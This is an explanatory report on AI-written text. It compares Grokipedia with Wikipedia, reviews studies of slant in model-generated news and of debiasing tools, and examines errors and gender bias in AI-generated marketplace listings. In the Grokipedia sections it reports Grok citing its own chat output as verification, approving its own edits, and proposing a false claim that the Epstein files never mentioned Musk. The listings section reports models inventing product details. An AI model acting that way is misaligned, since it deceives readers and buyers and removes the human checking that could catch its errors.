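xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Its model Grok writes the articles, and readers can only suggest changes. Musk has called Wikipedia "Wokepedia" and an extension of "legacy media propaganda". He said that Grok had been told to go through Wikipedia's top million articles, research the rest of the internet, correct mistakes and add context, as Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Many of the articles carry the label "Fact-checked by Grok".

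There is some evidence that Wikipedia is slanted. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) summarises earlier studies. One, by David Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found a mild to moderate tendency to describe right-of-centre public figures more negatively than left-of-centre ones. Others found slant in many articles on US politics, or traced it to an editing community that is mostly Western, white and male. The paper's own test, which also covers Grokipedia, found that Wikipedia is somewhat more favourable to politicians whose parties support gay rights or immigration. The effect is small, with party ideology explaining about 6% of the variation in how favourable Wikipedia's articles are.

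### How much Grokipedia copied

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of the 885,279 articles that Grokipedia had at launch and compared them with Wikipedia's articles of the same title. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the organisation behind Wikipedia, but did this study independently. Fifty-six percent of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. These averaged 0.90 for similarity in meaning to their Wikipedia counterparts, where 1 is a perfect match, while the others averaged 0.77.

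A Grokipedia article without a notice can still be copied from Wikipedia. The page on the Mejia power station in India has no notice, but its opening repeats Wikipedia's word for word, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Copying also sometimes removed the references. Tuquero ran Grokipedia's article "Monday" through a plagiarism checker and found a 96% match with Wikipedia's, but it listed none of the 22 references in Wikipedia's article, or any others.

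Grok rewrote contested subjects most. Among articles that Wikipedia's editors class as controversial, 93% lacked the notice, against 44% overall. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compares 17,790 pairs of articles, drawn from Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited pages, and finds the same split between articles that closely follow Wikipedia and articles that diverge sharply from it. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) reports that the rewritten group made up 66% of the pairs, a high share partly because heavily edited pages tend to be contentious. Grokipedia's articles are on average several times longer than Wikipedia's, with fewer references per word.

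### Which sources it cites

Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources as Wikipedia in total, but its sources are of lower quality. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared the two sites' citations on the same subjects, using a list in which Wikipedia's editors rate 880 frequently discussed websites. Because that list favours Wikipedia, they also used ratings from 0 to 1 that Lin and colleagues combined from several outside experts.

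| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites on Wikipedia's list | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites on the list | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to sites that Wikipedia has blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles that cite at least one blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites with an outside rating of 0.6 or more | 27.4% | 21.3% |

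The fourth row exaggerates the difference, because Grokipedia's articles have more citations and so more chances to include a bad one. Blacklisted sites are nine times as common on Grokipedia per article, and almost four times as common per citation. Both ratings leave out most of the sites that either encyclopedia cites. Very bad sources are a tiny share of Grokipedia's citations, but they include 42 citations of Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, and 34 of the conspiracy site InfoWars. Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects cite neither.

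Grokipedia also cites Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to conversations that people had with the chatbot and shared on X, Musk's social network. In one, a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. Grok's answer ended by describing its findings as partly speculative, and Grokipedia cited it for a sentence in the first section of Verhofstadt's entry. The claim, about how a food contamination scandal affected public trust, may well be true. But a reader who opens the citation finds only the same model's earlier output, so the claim appears verified although the citation gives no evidence for it.

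### Errors that checkers found

Tuquero found that where Grokipedia's text differed from Wikipedia's, the new material often had no reference, or one that didn't support it. Grokipedia added that the father of the Canadian singer Feist had died in May 2021, citing a 2017 list of the best Canadian indie rock songs, published while he was still alive. Another Grokipedia article cited the wrong chapter of a book by the military theorist Clausewitz. PolitiFact's article originally contained an error too. PolitiFact had written that Grokipedia got the order of the Nobel ceremony wrong, and withdrew the point when it turned out that Grokipedia was right.

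*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) counted errors more systematically. For 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects, a small OpenAI model extracted up to ten claims from each Grokipedia article and compared them with Wikipedia's article. Wikipedia supported 79.1% of the claims, contradicted 1.8% and neither supported nor contradicted 19.1%. If each article contributed ten claims and errors were spread randomly across articles, about one article in six would have at least one contradicted claim among its ten. A selection of other reputable websites contradicted 1.7% of the claims.

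Many of the unsettled claims may be correct details that Wikipedia leaves out, since the Grokipedia articles averaged more than 7,000 words. The share of contradicted claims is also a rough estimate. A person who rechecked 99 of the model's verdicts, 33 of each kind, counted 24 contradicted claims where the model had counted 33. Saeed and Razniewski built LLMpedia, an encyclopedia that a model writes entirely from memory. It did better on the same test, and Wikipedia contradicted only 0.8% of its claims. Its articles are much shorter, which may have helped, but the result suggests that Grok's access to the web did not make Grokipedia especially accurate.

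### Evidence of political slant

Yasseri and Mohammadi rated the political leaning of the news sources in each pair of articles. The sources shifted to the right in the pages that Grok had rewritten, mainly on history, religion, literature and art. Even there, most of Grokipedia's news sources leaned left, but less than Wikipedia's.

Vlahos and colleagues had four models (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) rate the Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles about 1,394 government members from around the world. They gave the models a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's and a scale from "strongly biased against" to "strongly biased in favor". On average, the models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased. These percentages mean little on their own, because Claude found bias in 85% of the Grokipedia articles and DeepSeek in 16%. But all four models rated Grokipedia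 as more biased, though the difference was small for Grok. When the researchers repeated a sample without the definition, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same, so the definition probably did not skew the result in Wikipedia's favor.

Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those whose parties support gay rights. Party ideology explained 22% of the variation in the ratings of its articles, almost four times as much as on Wikipedia. Models rated the articles, with no human raters, so the finding depends on how the models score bias. The ideology scores also describe parties, not individual politicians.

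*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) found a different pattern among US politicians. Its classifier estimates how likely each sentence's author is to support conservatives or liberals. Both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, Ohio's Republican governor, signed a law in 2019 banning abortion once a fetal heartbeat is detected. Grokipedia begins the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the estimated probability that the author supports conservatives rises from almost 0 to almost 1.

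In February 2026, 89% of 572 Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Among Democrats it was 53%, and the average shift was close to zero. Koch and Posztos explain this with a score that ranks members of Congress from left to right by their votes. For the 1,022 politicians with such a score, the shift is approximately

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × score

where a negative score means liberal and a positive shift means that Grokipedia reads as more conservative. The shift is zero at a score of about −0.3. Republicans, with positive scores, all move right on this line. Democrats lie on both sides of −0.3, so the most liberal move left, the moderates move right, and the average hides both. Overall, the apparent politics of the author changes about twice as fast with the politician's ideology on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia.

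One possible explanation is that Grok writes about each politician in the voice of that person's supporters. This could happen without anyone at xAI favouring a party, much as a model picks up slant from its sources. Koch and Posztos also found no significant extra shift for Republicans whose races Musk's political fund had spent money on, although they could compare only 27 such Republicans with 31 others.

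The classifier can't distinguish a sentence that takes a side from one that describes a politician's position, so part of the shift may come from Grokipedia's longer descriptions of positions. Article length alone doesn't explain the shift, since the ratio stayed close to two in the third of pairs with the most similar lengths. The result doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Vlahos and colleagues, because a biography can sound more liberal by describing a Democrat's views at length and still be less favourable by giving more weight to controversies. For example, the introduction to Grokipedia's article on Pramila Jayapal, a left-wing member of Congress, mentions the backlash when she called Israel a racist state.

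### A frozen encyclopedia

In Grokipedia's first months, the articles on politicians that Vlahos and colleagues studied shrank from an average of about 15,500 words in the first version to 6,500 in the second. Readers' suggestions were answered in a median of about three minutes. Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that by early 2026 Grok was making more than three-quarters of the suggestions itself and then deciding whether to accept them. It accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of people's. Some of its rejections were sensible, such as keeping a passing quarrel with a television host out of a politician's entry. But a day after the US government released documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that mentioned Musk several times, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the Epstein files had never mentioned him.

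DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found signs of a mass rewrite on 14 March. Afterwards the public edit log listed many accepted changes as rejected, even where the new wording was still in the article. Grokipedia seems to have stopped reviewing suggested edits on 24 April. In a sample of 34,519 pages, they found no decisions on suggestions after that date and 13,002 suggestions still pending in August. About 480 pages with archived copies from before and after the date showed no change in their text. Grokipedia's article on SpaceX didn't mention that the company had gone public in June, although several readers had submitted the news.

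The rewrite barely changed the political pattern. When Koch and Posztos collected the biographies again in November, the average shift for the same Republicans was 0.125, compared with 0.126 in February. By then Grokipedia had grown to more than six million articles. By March, AI systems had cited Wikipedia roughly 25 million times and Grokipedia about 356,000 times, so Grokipedia's errors can reach people who have never visited the site.

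### What people catch, and what they leave in

The sentence about Feist's father is the same kind of error that Wiki Education's staff found in the students' articles. On Wikipedia, anyone who opened the 2017 song list could have deleted it at once. On Grokipedia, they had to get the model that wrote it to accept the change, and since April even that has not been possible. Having a second person open the source is also the only one of these checks that would stop a chat with Grok from becoming a reference, since "Fact-checked by Grok" means little when Grok is also the source.

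But people check only a fraction of Wikipedia. Grokipedia copied the error in the power station article from Wikipedia, and Wiki Education examined only 178 of 3,078 articles. Checking a claim against its source also can't catch a mistake in the source. Editors use a list of website ratings to help keep out bad sources, but it covers only 880 sites.

Slant is even harder to remove this way. DeWine has long opposed abortion, and an editor could easily find a source for calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". Wikipedia deals with such wording through a separate neutrality rule and public argument among editors. Koch and Posztos cite research by Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu that found articles with more revisions are less biased. Revision helps on a governor's page, but few people argue over the page of a junior minister in a small country. Wikipedia still has the tilt that Vlahos and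 colleagues measured, after 25 years of editing.

Nobody has yet published a study in which people check the same number of randomly chosen claims from Wikipedia and Grokipedia against their cited sources. Such a study would show how much Wikipedia's human checking improves accuracy. Saeed and Razniewski used Wikipedia as the reference for one of their tests, so that test could not detect Wikipedia's own errors, and they did not run their other test on Wikipedia's articles.

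## Gender, racial and political slant in generated news

A single article rarely shows a slant, so researchers give a model the headlines of real news stories, have it write the articles, and compare them with what the newspapers published. Each pair covers the same event, so a difference that recurs across thousands of pairs probably comes from the model.

### Eight thousand headlines and seven models

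*Bias of AI-generated content* (Fang, Che and colleagues, 2024) had seven models write articles from the headlines of 8,629 *New York Times* and Reuters articles, such as "Argentina Wins the 2022 World Cup, Defeating France". The original articles date from December 2022 to April 2023, so the models were unlikely to have been trained on them. The oldest models were GPT-2 and Grover, both from 2019, and the newest were the original ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA-7B. All seven are now obsolete, so the study is mainly useful for its method.

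The researchers compared each pair of articles in three ways. They counted words that refer to men or women, or to White, Black or Asian people. A program scored the tone of sentences about each group from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). They also measured what share of an article's gender-related or race-related topics concerned each group. For example, if 4 of 10 gendered words are female in a newspaper's article and 2 of 10 are female in the model's version, the gap is 20 percentage points. The table gives the average gaps for the model that usually did worst and the one that usually did best.

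| Average gap from the newspaper's article | GPT-2 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered words | 32.0 points | 15.4 points |
| Race-related words | 40.3 points | 23.3 points |
| Tone of sentences about men or women | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Gendered topics | 29.1 points | 24.5 points |
| Race-related topics | 54.5 points | 31.6 points |

These gaps show only the size of a difference, not which group is disadvantaged. The clearest evidence on that concerns race. In all seven models' articles, the White share of race-related words was higher than in the newspapers and the Black share was lower. Grover's White share was 20.1 percentage points higher and its Black share 11.7 points lower. For ChatGPT, the differences were 2.4 and 1.9 points.

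When the newspaper's article contained female words, ChatGPT's version had a lower female share 56.6% of the time, which Fang and colleagues treat as prejudice against women. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they left out articles with no female words, where the share could not fall. Suppose the female share in newspaper articles is 0%, 50% or 100%, equally often, and a second writer with no tilt against women picks one of the same three values at random. Among the articles that contain female words, the second writer's version would still have a lower share half the time and a higher one only a sixth of the time.

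On tone, however, ChatGPT's sentences about women were more negative than the newspaper's in only 39.5% of articles. Models tend to write positively about everyone. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2024) found more fear and disgust and less joy in news by people than in news by six models, and the web-wide study also found AI-written pages more positive.

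The prompt can matter more than the model. Fang and colleagues also told each model to write as a journalist who believes in "Androcentrism", or male superiority. ChatGPT refused 89% of these requests. Of the articles it did write, 60% gave less space to female topics than the newspaper had, up from 26% with the ordinary prompt. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) found a similar contrast in generated career essays. With a neutral prompt, essays about men and women scored almost the same for "agentic" language, which presents people as leading and achieving (0.61 and 0.59). With a deliberately biased prompt, the scores were 0.63 for men and 0.29 for women. An editor who receives only the finished draft can't tell which kind of prompt produced it.

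### Is a newspaper a fair yardstick?

A story headed "Airline cuts profit forecast" may quote a female analyst, but a model given only the headline has no information about her and would leave her out, as would another journalist. Fang and colleagues did not have people write from the same headlines, so nobody knows how much of ChatGPT's 15-point gap is slant and how much is guesswork from too little information. Newsrooms such as Cleveland.com's give the model a reporter's notes, which should reduce the guesswork.

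Newspapers also have slants of their own. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the articles they collected contain far more male words than female ones. Because they measure a model's gap against the newspaper, a model that copied the newspaper's neglect of women exactly would have no gap. If 30% of a newspaper's gendered words are female and a model raises the share to 50%, its gap is 20 points, worse than ChatGPT's average.

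The researchers defend their test by arguing that the headline fixes the subject, so the test covers how a story is told and not which stories a newspaper chooses. This is reasonable for many subjects, since a report on a men's World Cup final should mention more men than women. The test is therefore a fairer measure of how a model describes the people in a story than of who gets into the news.

Averages can also hide differences. In *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) took real questions about jobs, education, money and health from online forums, and put each to several models as a man's question and as a woman's. On average, neither sex got more information, but on most individual questions one got a noticeably better answer, and these differences cancelled out. Some of them would appear even if the question stayed the same, because a model rarely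 gives the same answer twice. But they can still affect a person who asks one question or reads one profile.

### How newer models frame political news

Political slant is harder to count than male and female words. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, on a collection of articles labelled left, centre or right. The labels use the categories of AllSides, a company that rates the political leaning of US media. The models first labelled 12,000 articles, a third from each category. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best but matched the collection's labels only 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The commercial models labelled too many articles as centre.

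The models then summarised 1,000 other articles in about 100 tokens each, with instructions to be faithful to the article, be centrist, lean left, or lean right. Gemini 3 Pro labelled the results. Summaries that missed their target were usually centrist and hardly ever leaned the opposite way.

| Summaries that matched the instruction | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 92% | 83% |
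| GPT-5 | 89% | 94% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 97% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64% | 95% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52% | 95% | 32% |

The four smaller open models succeeded in writing a right-leaning summary between 7% and 17% of the time. All nine models were better at writing left-leaning summaries than right-leaning ones. The models that wrote the summaries could be slanted, or Gemini could recognise left-leaning text more readily. Because Gemini was the only judge, there is no way to tell which. The four models that Vlahos and colleagues used to judge Grokipedia's biographies disagreed widely.

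The judge, Gemini, also affects the result that matters most for ordinary news summaries. Summaries written to be faithful kept the original article's label only 38% to 44% of the time, but Gemini agreed with the labels on full articles only about 47% of the time. Most of the apparent loss of slant therefore comes from disagreement between Gemini and the labels, and the summaries themselves may account for only 3 to 9 points. The high scores for centrist summaries are also weak evidence, because a judge that called everything centrist would give them 100%.

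Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models cautious, and that Grok 4 has less of it. They did not vary the training, so this is a guess. But a drift towards the centre fits the finding stated in the title of *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026). Asking models about their views is a poor substitute for examining what they write. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that models reproduce a country's gender pattern when asked about it, but favour men when they generate media in the local language.

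### Two accurate reports of the same vote

Suppose a city council votes 7 to 5 to limit rent increases to 3% a year. Its housing department estimates that this will help 12,000 households. A local builder says he has dropped plans for 400 flats because of it. A model could begin its report in either of these ways:

- **Version A:** The council voted on Tuesday to protect tenants from rent increases above 3%, which will help an estimated 12,000 households. "I can finally plan ahead," said Maria Lund, who rents a flat near the harbour.
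- **Version B:** The council pushed through a rent cap on Tuesday by just two votes. "We can't build at a loss," said Jon Ek, a builder who has dropped plans for 400 flats.

| Choice | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A tenant | A builder |
| Verb | "protect" | "pushed through" |
| Omission | The 400 flats and the close vote | The 12,000 households and the 3% limit |

Every statement in both versions is accurate, so a fact-checker would pass either one. An editor should replace both verbs with "voted for", but version A would still quote only the tenant, and version B would still leave out the 12,000 households. The editor could notice these omissions only if they knew about the builder or the housing department's estimate from another source.

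### More variety, fewer names

Rewriting other outlets' stories, as Quartz does, can make omissions more common. Johansen and Baumann (2025) simulated this in *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information*, using 104,761 Danish news articles from 2022. They sorted the articles by topic and replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of them with a model's rewrites of other articles on the same topic. They then used software to score how similar in meaning the articles on each topic were.

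Whether the rewrites made the news more uniform depended on how varied the coverage already was. Many Danish outlets carry copy from the same news agency, Ritzau, so their articles started out very similar (0.838 out of 1). All three models tested made this coverage more varied when they rewrote single articles. Without the stories that relied on Ritzau, similarity started lower, at 0.762, and the same kind of rewriting raised it.

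Johansen and Baumann took 1,700 Ritzau stories that a journalist had adapted for a particular outlet and had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 adapt the same originals for the same outlets. The journalists left out 11.8% of the names of people, places and organisations in the originals, and the model left out 25.4%. The gap was smaller for numbers, of which the journalists left out 11.3% and the model 14.8%. Across the simulations, the set-ups that produced the most varied wording also tended to lose the most names and numbers. The model left out less when the prompt asked only for minimal edits or told it to preserve the facts, so a newsroom can reduce these losses by changing its prompt.

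Johansen and Baumann counted a missing key witness the same as a missing suburb, so their study can't show whether the omissions favour one side. But a story that loses a quarter of its names is more likely to leave out the one person who disagreed. Depending on the set-up, the rewrites also contained 12% to 27% new names, and the study did not check whether those were correct. A program that lists names present in only one of the two texts would let an editor quickly find both the missing and the added names.

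### Software that removes slant

Software might be able to remove slant that people can't easily spot. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a system that writes a news article from a Reddit discussion, marks the sentences it classifies as biased and offers neutral replacements. On a test set drawn mostly from an existing collection of sentences, the replacements cut the bias score by 91.5%. But the score came from the same detector that marks the sentences, and no readers judged the result. The published examples are not impressive. In one, the system deleted the word "contentious", and in another, it cut "careful" from "a careful blend of diplomacy" and turned "US-China" into "us-china".

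Human reviewers can find much more remaining bias in rewritten news than a language model does. In *Neutralizing the Narrative*, Kuo, Chu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o Mini rewrite biased paragraphs from American crime reports, then asked both the same model and paid annotators whether any bias remained. With the best prompt, the model judged 86.4% of the extremely biased paragraphs free of bias after rewriting, while the annotators judged only 44.8% free of bias.

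Some of the prompts also had the model replace loaded quotations with paraphrases. If a police chief calls protesters "animals", the neutral version might report that he criticised them. That is calmer, but it removes the most newsworthy fact in the paragraph. Kuo and colleagues intended these prompts for readers who are sensitive to biased language, and a newspaper would have good reason not to use them.

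*Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a headline's framing changed how misleading and how severe four Chinese models judged it to be. Giving the models the article as well reduced the effect on severity ratings by 54% to 80%.

*Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026) is the best test of automatic correction with real readers. It reports two preregistered experiments, for which the researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. From 20 opinion headlines by MSNBC, a left-leaning American broadcaster, they used the ten that conservatives in a pilot study had trusted least. Columnists had written the headlines, so the experiments tested a model as an editor, not a writer.

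In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotional words in ten headlines with milder ones. "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" became "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate". Each of 176 conservatives read all ten headlines, some in the original wording and some in the new. The new wording raised trust by a statistically insignificant 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. It also had no significant effect on how biased or complete the headlines seemed, or on how willing readers were to consider the view.

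Feroz and Kunst repeated the experiment with simulated readers, which were copies of a model, each given the age, sex, race and attitudes of one real participant. The simulated readers rated the new headlines 0.27 points higher on trust, and also as less biased and more complete. Five other OpenAI models, up to GPT-5, gave the same result. A newsroom that tested the tool only on simulated readers would have wrongly concluded that it worked.

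In the second experiment, the model could change the framing as well as the words. The rewritten headline said that Trump's action on the Civil Rights Act was "viewed as permitting discrimination", and the summary below it described the order's purpose as simplifying hiring rules. The 176 conservatives trusted the rewritten headlines 0.37 points more and found them less biased. Trust also rose by 0.16 points among the 172 liberals, MSNBC's natural audience, although three of the six models had predicted that the rewriting would put them off. Simulated conservatives' ratings of bias also changed nearly three times as much as those of real conservatives.

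The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the headlines with the most room for improvement. They also tested only headlines, all from one outlet, so a reframed headline above an unchanged article might work less well. When other conservatives compared the versions side by side, they saw a change in the factual claims in 38% of cases for the deeper rewriting, against 24% for the word swaps.

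An editor could overrate such a tool because an editor approving a change usually sees both versions, while the public sees only one. When 100 conservatives saw the original and word-swapped headlines together, they rated the new ones as less biased, at 59.4 out of 100 against 63.1 for the originals. Among readers who saw only one version of each headline, the difference was not significant.

### What would neutral mean?

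These studies define neutral text differently. Fang and colleagues treat a text as neutral if it matches a respected newspaper, and Kennedy and colleagues if a judge labels it centrist. Feroz and Kunst measured whether conservatives found a liberal headline less biased, which is closer to measuring whether political opponents accept it.

Newsrooms have good reason to aim for text that opponents accept. News agencies sell the same story to papers with different politics, so journalists already know how to write copy that both sides will print. A newsroom can test a draft by showing it to people from each side, without having to decide who is right about rent control. Acceptance also matters for accuracy, because someone who dismisses a true report over one hostile word doesn't learn what happened. The second experiment suggests that a rewrite can reach opponents without losing supporters.

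The opposing argument is that text acceptable to everyone can be less true. If one side is wrong about a fact, a writer may have to blur the fact to satisfy both. The political centre also differs between countries, so a centrist position in Denmark may be on the left in the United States. Even neutral wording leaves the writer to choose what to include. If research showed that rent caps rarely stop construction, giving the tenant and the builder equal space would mislead readers, even though it looks fair. Kuo and colleagues accept that identifying bias is subjective. Feroz and Kunst say that their method removes signs of partisanship rather than making a text more accurate, and that it would also make false headlines more believable.

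Much of this disagreement goes away once an editor separates disputed values from disputed facts. Whether rent control is fair is a question of values, so wording that both sides accept is a sensible goal. Whether Trump's order makes it easier for employers to discriminate is largely a question about what the order changes. If it clearly does, "viewed as permitting discrimination" presents a fact as an opinion. If lawyers disagree about it, the original headline was too strong and the rewrite is better. A model that has only the headline can't tell which is the case, so someone has to check the claim before anyone softens the wording, as Feroz and Kunst recommend.

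## AI-written product descriptions and the sellers who approve them

Online marketplaces offer software that writes product descriptions and rely on sellers, who usually have the item at hand, to check and approve the text. Sellers had built more than 300 million eBay listings with AI features by August 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *eBay promotes its AI listing tools as leveling the field* (2026). A year earlier, Modern Retail's *The Marketplace Boom* (2025) put the number at 200 million.

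### From a few attributes to a paragraph

A seller gives the software a title, a photo or a short list of attributes, such as brand, colour and size, and a model writes a title, bullet points and a description. Amazon also accepts the address of the seller's website, or a spreadsheet with a few details about many products. eBay's newest version builds the whole listing from photos, according to Value Added Resource's *Magical Listing Revisited*.

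Some of the details a model adds are sound inferences. In PYMNTS's *Amazon Deploys Generative AI to Help Sellers Create Product Listings*, Amazon vice president Robert Tekiela gave the example of a table with a listed diameter, which a model can infer is round. But models have also learned that descriptions of clothes usually mention the fabric, so if the seller leaves it blank, the model will tend to write a likely one, much as it makes up a plausible birthday for someone it knows nothing about.

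eBay's tool generated a 65-word description from one listing's title, "3'x5' Rainbow pride flag", and its category for garden flags. *Understanding Gender Bias in AI-Generated Product Descriptions* (Kelly, Tahaei and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the description. The table lists its factual claims.

| Claim in the description | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A pride flag, 3 by 5 feet | Supported | Title |
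| "Vibrant colors" | Inferred | "Rainbow" in the title |
| Suitable for a yard or garden | Inferred | Category |
| Expresses support for LGBTQ+ people | Inferred | General knowledge about the flag |
| "Durable materials" | Made up | None |
| Can withstand different weather conditions | Made up | None |
| "Intricate design" | Made up | None, and pride flags usually have plain stripes |

The made-up claims about material and weather may be true. The seller could check the material by reading the label, but a buyer has only the description.

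In another of the study's examples, the description of a toy Porsche called it a "limited edition", although this wasn't in the input shown. A collector might pay more because of that claim. The description of a pair of New Balance running shoes also mentioned a rubber outsole that wasn't in the input, but that is a safer addition. Many shops sell the same shoe, so the model has probably learned from their pages what the sole is made of, but it can't have learned anything about one particular second-hand coat.

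### How often the text is wrong

Most published error rates come from experiments, not live listings. In *A Multimodal, Multitask System for Generating E-Commerce Text Listings from Images*, Singh (2025), an independent researcher, had a model write each listing from a single photo and measured a factual hallucination rate of 12.7%. The rate fell to 7.1% when the model first listed the product's predicted attributes and then wrote from that list. Such a list could also help sellers, who can check ten attributes faster than a paragraph.

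In *Attribute-Aware Controlled Product Generation with LLMs for E-commerce* (2026), researchers had a model create product entries as training data for other software. Experts who checked 2,000 of these entries found that 99.6% sounded natural but only 96.5% had valid attribute values. Sellers who read only for style would therefore miss most of the entries with invalid values.

A study by Amazon researchers is closer to what sellers do. In *A Use-Case Specific Dataset for Measuring Dimensions of Responsible Performance*, Sagae, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 5,145 products from Amazon.com and had Llama 3.2 11B, a small open model, write a description from each product's feature list. Software then scored how closely each description matched the seller's own in meaning. The average was 0.95 out of 1, which doesn't mean that 95% of the claims were right. The scoring treated the seller's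 description as correct, although sellers exaggerate. When a seller promised that a product would "help active thinking" and the model kept to the listed features, its description lost points for leaving out the promise. A single wrong word, such as "cotton" for "polyester", would probably change the score very little.

Most of the output from Amazon's early attempts to improve its catalogue with language models was unreliable, and little of it improved sales, according to *Catalog AI*, a course page that draws on a *Harvard Business Review* article. *AI Output Quality Governance*, an unsigned secondary account, says that only 20% was reliable at first and that 80% now passes initial checks. Even if both figures are right, they measure different things, because a text can pass an automatic check and still be wrong.

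Models also misstate details that the seller supplied. In an example from *EcomEdit* (2024), a model described a laptop as having up to 4GB of memory, although the product title listed 12GB. A model also described a ceramic-coated frying pan as stainless steel. HKU SPACE's *Going beyond AI assistants*, a copy of a post by Amazon's cloud business, warns that a model may mistake a knife block's "capacity", meaning its number of slots, for its dimensions.

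When an AI tool misidentifies a product in a photo, it can get the whole listing wrong. Shopifreaks reports that Liz Morton, who covers eBay, gave the site's newest listing tool a picture of a sea turtle mousepad. The tool identified it as a ceramic plaque and then as a refrigerator magnet, and the error carried over into the title, category and item details. A seller who checked would notice that mistake, but might well overlook the wrong amount of memory in a listing for a computer.

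### Gender bias in eBay's descriptions

Kelly and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 product descriptions that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had written and eBay sellers had posted in September 2023. Twenty annotators flagged 7,527 of them as potentially biased, partly because some misunderstood the task and flagged phrases such as "great for any baseball fan". The researchers then used GPT-4o to narrow these to 120, and four experts in diversity or AI testing commented on 30 each.

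The researchers sorted the comments into six categories of gender bias. They measured these in 50,000 descriptions by GPT-3.5 and 50,000 by eBay's own model from July 2024, mostly by searching for typical phrases.

| Category | Example | GPT-3.5 | eBay's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body size assumptions | A size 4 dress is "a great fit for most" | 10.1% of clothing | 14.3% of clothing |
| Target group exclusion | Pajama pants "designed exclusively for men" | 8.6% of clothing, shoes and accessories | 11.4% of the same |
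| Target group assumptions | A baby bottle is a must-have "for any mom" | 43 of 50,000 | 45 of 50,000 |
| Bias in advertised features | Boys' jeans are tough, girls' are flattering | Frequency not measured | Frequency not measured |
| Product–activity associations | Men's sunglasses are for hiking, women's for errands | Frequency not measured | Frequency not measured |
| Persuasion disparities | "Order today" | 27.0% of men's products, 21.5% of women's | 24.2% of men's, 21.3% of women's |

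Some of these biases come from the task of selling. A second-hand dress exists in one size, and the model takes that fact and presents it as a selling point. Sellers want to reach likely buyers, so the model names some, even if nobody told it who the product is for. Differences in the strength of the sales pitch have no equivalent in news articles. The stereotypes about features and activities are more familiar, and resemble the slants that researchers have found in generated news and career essays.

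An assumption about body size can also be a factual error. One description said a medium dress suited women of all sizes, which could lead someone to buy a dress that doesn't fit. In the output of eBay's model, such phrases were almost as common for men's clothing (14.2%) as for women's (14.3%), so they excluded people by size more than by gender. The phrase search did not count remarks about a woman's "curves", which were specific to women's clothes.

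For the two categories without a frequency, the researchers made paired versions of 50 products that differed only in whether the product was for men or women, or boys or girls. Each model wrote 500 descriptions per pair. Even with words such as "women" hidden, a simple program identified the intended group more than 90% of the time. The researchers chose the products from descriptions that the experts had commented on, so the result shows that the slant is systematic for such items but not how common it is across eBay.

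GPT-4o's filter probably missed many biased descriptions. Clothing, shoes and accessories made up 22% of the 10,000 descriptions. If 8.6% of those had phrases such as "made for men", about 190 descriptions did, more than the 120 that GPT-4o kept for all kinds of bias combined. Yet one researcher read 200 descriptions that GPT-4o had not flagged and found no problems. A phrase like "made for men" seems harmless in a single listing. By contrast, the annotators, who were told to be cautious, flagged three-quarters of the descriptions they reviewed.

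Much of this slant was already in shops' own text. *Gender Representation Across Online Retail Products* (Pessach and Poblete, 2024) found stereotypes in product text on Amazon. Text for girls' toys more often emphasised creativity and compassion, while text for boys' toys more often emphasised critical thinking. Sagae and colleagues found more sexually explicit language in text for women's products, both in the generated versions and in the sellers' originals. Kelly and colleagues did not compare eBay's AI descriptions with human-written ones, so their study can't show whether the tool made eBay more biased.

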